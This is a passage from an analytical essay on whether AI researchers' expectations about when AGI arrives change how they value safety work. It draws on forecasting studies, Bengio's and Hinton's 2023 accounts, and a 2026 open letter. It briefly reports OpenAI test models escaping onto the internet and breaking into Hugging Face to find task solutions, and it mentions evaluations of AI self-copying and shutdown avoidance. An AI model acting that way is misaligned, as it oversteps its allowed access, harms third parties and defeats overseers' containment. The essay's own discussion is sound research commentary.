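If an AI catastrophe requires powerful AI, these medians imply that the concerned group gave powerful AI about a 23% chance of causing one by 2100 (20 divided by 88). The sceptics gave it about 0.13%. Nearly all of the disagreement in these figures concerns what happens after powerful AI arrives. If the sceptics had used the concerned group's forecast of powerful AI's arrival, their estimate of the risk would still have been about 0.12%.

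But distance to AGI could still explain some of the disagreement, because a group could give a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 while expecting it in either 2040 or 2080. Arrival in 2080 would leave 20 years for a catastrophe before 2100, rather than 60. With the same small risk each year, the total risk would be about a third as large, whereas the groups' final forecasts differ by a factor of more than 160. Timing matters more if the danger takes a long time to develop. One sceptic said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because AGI would take longer to arrive, then need time to become misaligned and a long time to kill everybody.

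The groups did differ on when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, with median dates 405 years apart. But the answer depends on how much power AI has as well as how capable it is. Someone who thought AGI was close would still give a late date if they expected very capable machines to stay under human control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the gap between the sceptics' dates for powerful AI and for displacement among the things not yet explained.

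The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as a halving of the population or a collapse in people's well-being. This fits the idea that they disagreed largely about when harm would come. But Rosenberg and colleagues had also widened the range of outcomes, so the longer period alone can't explain why the forecasts were closer.

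They identified four main sources of disagreement. One was how long AI would take to become far more capable than people in every relevant domain, which is a question about distance to something beyond AGI. People who agreed on that timing could still disagree on the other three: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human being, and how well society would respond.

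*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, also finds a limited role for forecasts. It breaks the speakers' arguments into premises and looks for those at the root of their disagreements. On existential risk, 26% of the root premises were forecasts, and 40% were claims about what causes what. Forecasts were still overrepresented among the root premises, since they made up only 11% of all the premises. Podcast guests are not a sample of machine-learning researchers, and the categories don't isolate distance to AGI. For example, a claim that more computing power will never produce understanding is about both cause and effect and technical distance.

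### What would have changed their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and could be expected to change people's estimates of the risk. This is looser than the sense CFAR teaches, because the answer didn't have to change anyone's conclusion. From about 250 ideas, the researchers chose the most promising for forecasting.

The question most likely to reduce the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Learning the answer would narrow the 23-point gap between a typical pair, one from each side, by about one percentage point. Most of the expected narrowing came from the chance that nobody would find such abilities, which would reassure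 the concerned group.

Several questions about faster progress were less useful for reducing disagreement. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answers to those about AI coding and solving new mathematical problems would slightly widen the disagreement between a typical pair. Two people who see the same advance may both decide that AGI is closer, but only the one who thinks AGI is dangerous will raise her estimate of the risk by much.

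Shorter timelines mattered to some of the concerned participants. One gave a 35% chance of catastrophe and added 10 percentage points for the shorter timelines that a positive METR finding would imply. Distance to AGI was not a crux in the stricter sense for this person, because 35% is already alarming without the increase.

One question bore much more directly on the value of safety research. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would happen if, by 2030, there were a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, and the median sceptic would not change their forecast.

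The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so their answer can't be due to a belief that it never will. They may have thought the risk was already too small for a solution to reduce it much, or they may have distrusted the judges, whom the concerned group would choose. Some still considered the problem serious. One called a 1% risk "a high risk", and another thought the right policy was the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance.

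## Researchers who revised their estimates since 2023

The surveys mostly compare different people, so they can't show what happens when one researcher comes to think AGI is closer. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both said publicly that they had come to think AGI was closer. Until then, neither had treated loss of control as an urgent problem.

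### Bengio's account

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio wrote that he had previously thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" but now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

His old view of safety work was close to what Littman and Wiedenbeck told Kaufman. Human-level AI seemed so distant that he imagined it working quite differently from current methods, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety but was content to keep working on deliberate reasoning in neural networks.

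When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought the only fundamental changes were probably more computing power and longer training or better data. He had also spent over two years on a new training method that might supply the reasoning these systems still lacked. He therefore lowered his estimates of both the technical distance to AGI and the time needed to reach it, but he didn't conclude that scale alone would be enough.

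He says he revised his estimate before he formed most of his new opinions about safety. His concern grew over the winter and spring, and he signed an open letter asking for more caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. That summer he testified to the US Senate about the risks.

The best evidence that distance mattered to him comes from 2019, when he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He understood the argument that a superhuman AI might pursue goals people didn't intend, but he thought the danger would become relevant only in a distant future, and he carried on with his research. The argument changed his work only once he thought AGI might be near. Both Russell's argument and the shorter distance seem to have been necessary for that change.

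Bengio had already approved of other people's safety research, but he changed his mind about how urgent it was and whether he should be involved. He might have given the same answer in 2019 and 2023 to a questionnaire that asked only whether the field should do some safety research.

Some of his other reasons for concern don't depend on when AGI arrives. He worried that people could cheaply retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes, and that programs such as AutoGPT had already turned a chatbot into an agent that could act on the internet. He thought about his 20-month-old grandson. He also came to believe that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman, because computers can copy what they learn to one another far faster than people can talk.

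Bengio suspected that psychology had played a part too. Accepting the risk meant asking whether his life's work had been harmful, and he thought people in that position tend to find comfort in reassuring arguments, such as "AGI is centuries away." If he had believed that partly because it was comforting, then his reluctance to see his work as dangerous had lengthened his timeline, which is partly the reverse of the causation Kaufman proposed. Bengio can't easily tell from memory how much of this happened, and nobody had recorded his earlier answers.

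### Hinton's account

The LessWrong post *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* gathers what Hinton told newspapers, broadcasters and Twitter users that spring. The table lists his estimates beside his remarks about the danger. The last remark comes from a Reuters interview that Daniel (2023) quotes in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*.

| 2023 | Earlier estimate, as he recalled it | New estimate | Remark about the danger |
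|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 20 to 50 years | 20 years or less | Shared the concern "a bit" |
| 1 May | 30 to 50 years or longer | No figure | Part of him regretted his life's work |
| Early May | – | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | Close enough to justify working very hard on it now |

Hinton described his old estimate twice in five weeks, and the two versions differed by about ten years, perhaps because he was talking about "general purpose AI" in March and about machines smarter than people in May. More importantly, he sounded much more worried in May, though his new estimate had hardly changed. He may have been equally worried in March but less willing to say so because he had not yet left Google. He told CNN that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

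A comparison between computers and brains changed Hinton's mind. He used to think that computer models were worse than the brain and that improving them would help to explain it. By 2023 he thought they might learn better than the brain does. He pointed out that large language models had about a trillion connections, against a hundred trillion in a person, yet held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge. Ten thousand copies of a model could also train on different data and share everything they learned, which people can't do.

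In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton said he was shocked that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny. GPT-4 also impressed him when he gave it a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. In the puzzle, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 suggested painting the blue rooms yellow.

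Hinton's new opinion of computers gave him two separate reasons to worry. If machines already learn better than brains, AGI is probably closer than he thought, and it is also more likely to outwit the people trying to control it. His shorter timeline and his greater concern could therefore both come from this change of opinion, without either causing the other. Hinton did cite distance when he said he used to think the existential risk was "way off" and now found it serious and fairly close. But his statements don't show whether he would have spoken out if he had thought digital minds were superior but still a century away.

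Hinton doubted that people could control a smarter machine even before he shortened his estimate. He had told a reporter that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, a remark quoted in comments on another LessWrong post, *Geoff Hinton quits Google*. In the same period he told Bostrom that he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He made almost the same point about control to CNN in 2023, this time as a warning. Like Bengio, he seems to have known the argument for years without acting on it. He told The Spectator that he had always "kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence.

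Hinton argued in May 2023 that developers should put comparable resources into making AI safe and building it. In a later interview, he suggested that companies use about a third of their computing power for safety research, according to CBS News, and put the chance of AI taking control from people at 10% to 20%. By then he thought AGI could arrive in ten years or less, Fortune reported.

Hinton came to think the problem was urgent, but he remained unsure that it was tractable, and Kaufman's hypothesis was about tractability. "I'm not sure there is a solution," he said in 2023. He also didn't plan to do much of the work himself. He was 75 and said he was no longer as good at technical research. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2025 he was urging companies to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would want to protect people.

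The cases of Bengio and Hinton cannot show how often a shorter timeline leads researchers to value safety work more. They aren't independent, since Bengio took the argument about computers sharing knowledge from a talk by Hinton. They are also famous because both men changed their views on safety as well as their timelines. A researcher who cut her timeline from 50 years to 10 but still thought safety work was pointless would have had little to announce. Many conference authors must also have shortened their timelines between 2022 and 2023, yet support for more safety research hardly rose. Either few of them reacted as Bengio and Hinton did, or the survey question didn't capture the change, as might have happened with Bengio.

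### People who combine the views differently

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to transform the economy gradually over decades. In 2025 he debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk who thought there was a good chance of much faster change within a few years. Narayanan argued that AI systems will have to learn many tasks inside real organizations, where mistakes are expensive and people tolerate few of them, and that this would limit the speed of progress however capable the systems were in a laboratory.

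On some questions, Narayanan drew the conclusion that Kaufman's hypothesis predicts. He thought it was premature to plan for a world in which AI runs whole companies, and that nobody yet had the knowledge to do it usefully, which is a stronger form of Ord's nearsightedness. Narayanan compared such planning to preparing for industrialization in the 1760s without being able to foresee electricity.

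He still favoured a good deal of safety work that doesn't depend on AGI being near. His own group was trying to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their capability. He wanted somebody to revive a competition, last held in 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended computer networks, so that researchers could track which side was gaining. He also thought people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself. He argued that if weak models spread first, society can build defences before it faces strong ones.

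Cotra and Narayanan both supported policies that would let outsiders measure what AI companies' systems were doing. They disagreed more about restricting open models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan thought speculative future risks were a weak justification for such restrictions, while Cotra worried that by the time there was evidence of the risks, it would be too late to impose restrictions. She thought their biggest difference was over how quickly, and with how little warning, the risks might appear.

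Cotra described a hypothetical company whose internal records showed AI systems reaching the level of team leader, handling purchases and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. The pace of change inside companies is therefore a crux for him, roughly in CFAR's sense, though he didn't say which conclusions he would drop.

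The forum post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* does not consider AGI very likely to come very soon, but it strongly supports safety work. It calls for people to work on plans for AGI in 20 or 50 years as well as plans for the next ten. On this view, a longer timeline changes which projects are worth doing but doesn't make the field less valuable. LeCun held a milder version of this position in 2015.

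People who are alarmed about AI aren't necessarily enthusiastic about ordinary safety work either. Nate Soares of MIRI has written of the "utter futility" of security measures once AI systems begin seriously improving themselves. He gave no date in that passage, but a researcher who shared his view could expect AGI within five years and still reject most of the experiments in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* because she thought they would fail.

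Even people who agree on a probability can disagree about what to do. Bengio quoted the physicist Leo Szilard's account of a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction about a 10% chance and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought they should conservatively assume it would happen and take every precaution. Someone with Fermi's attitude might not think safety work very important even at Kaufman's upper threshold of 10%.

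### Amodei and the letter of July 2026

Amodei has gained more influence over how AI develops than anyone else Kaufman interviewed in 2017. He became chief executive of Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models. On 28 July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. John Schulman and Chris Olah, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with him, also signed it.

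Amodei's signature is weak evidence about whether distance to AGI changes researchers' minds about safety work, because he already favoured that work when Kaufman met him. Littman and Wiedenbeck would be better subjects because both rejected it when AGI seemed too far away. An interviewer could ask whether their estimates have changed and, if so, whether they now find today's safety research useful.

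The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories warn that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

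This request is about governance, and a person could sign without an opinion on technical safety research. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the vagueness was deliberate, since it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The sentence about automating research describes what companies believe, so signing doesn't commit anyone to a short timeline either.

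### What the signatures can and cannot separate

Many people who build the most advanced systems signed the letter, perhaps because seeing AGI approach made them more cautious, but their workplaces may also have influenced them. According to a count quoted by thezvi, which used LinkedIn employee numbers, about 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its laboratory DeepMind. Anthropic's rate was about five times Google's, although both companies build frontier models. Anthropic's staff may expect AGI sooner, but they may also have joined because they cared about safety, or found it easier to sign a letter that their chief executive had signed.

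AI company employees also see unreleased models and how they fail. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* connects the letter to an incident earlier that month. OpenAI models being tested on hacking tasks got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for the solutions. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the break-in as a warning when he signed the letter. An incident like that can persuade someone that AI is difficult to control without changing their estimate of when AGI will arrive.

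Selection is the hardest problem. In the same count, only about 4% of the three companies' employees had signed. Suppose half the employees expected AGI within ten years, and every signatory was among them. Then only about 8% of the employees who expected it that soon signed. Many of the others may never have seen the letter, or may have feared for their jobs, so not signing doesn't show that they disagreed. The employee counts also include sales staff and recruiters, some of whom signed. Nobody asked the people who didn't sign when they expected AGI, and without that comparison the signatures can't show a link.

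The comments are more informative because they give reasons. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), is a copy of the list made on launch day, with public comments from 70 signatories. Several mentioned how close advanced AI seemed. Michael Tontchev, who leads a platform for safety evaluations at Meta, expected superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years and wrote that the controls people would need were not on track to be ready. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, thought the leading laboratories were very close to AI that surpasses the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, plausible within two years, and that work on coordination was therefore urgent. Prakash Murugesan, a research engineer at Meta, said the risks of self-improving AI were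 no longer a distant concern.

Tontchev's reasoning is closest to Kaufman's hypothesis, since he thinks time is short and the problem might be solvable. But he already worked on safety, so we can't tell from his comment whether his timeline led him there. Zhao builds models, which makes him a more interesting case, though he didn't say what he used to think. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that progress was much faster than he had expected even a year earlier and that the pace scared him. He did not say whether he had valued safety work less before.

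Other signatories gave reasons that would hold almost regardless of how far away AGI is. Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team that works on overseeing AI systems, called oversight "a tractable problem" that needs more research and time. Xerxes Dotiwalla, also at Google, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. An anonymous Google employee wanted to spend time on understanding AI even if the risk was very low. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down later.

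Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, reported the kind of change Narayanan had asked to see, though it is only part of what Cotra had described. He wrote that the models did more of the work every month, including designing experiments and analysing the results.

Progress in AI could also change views of safety work by making that work more productive, as one reaction to the letter suggests. A commenter whom thezvi identifies only as Nick used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have changed nothing. After seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew, he came to think an extra six months might be decisive. On this view, the months just before AGI are worth more for safety work than earlier ones. A researcher who had foreseen this in 2017 would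 have had reason to expect safety work to matter a great deal eventually, but also to leave much of it until later.
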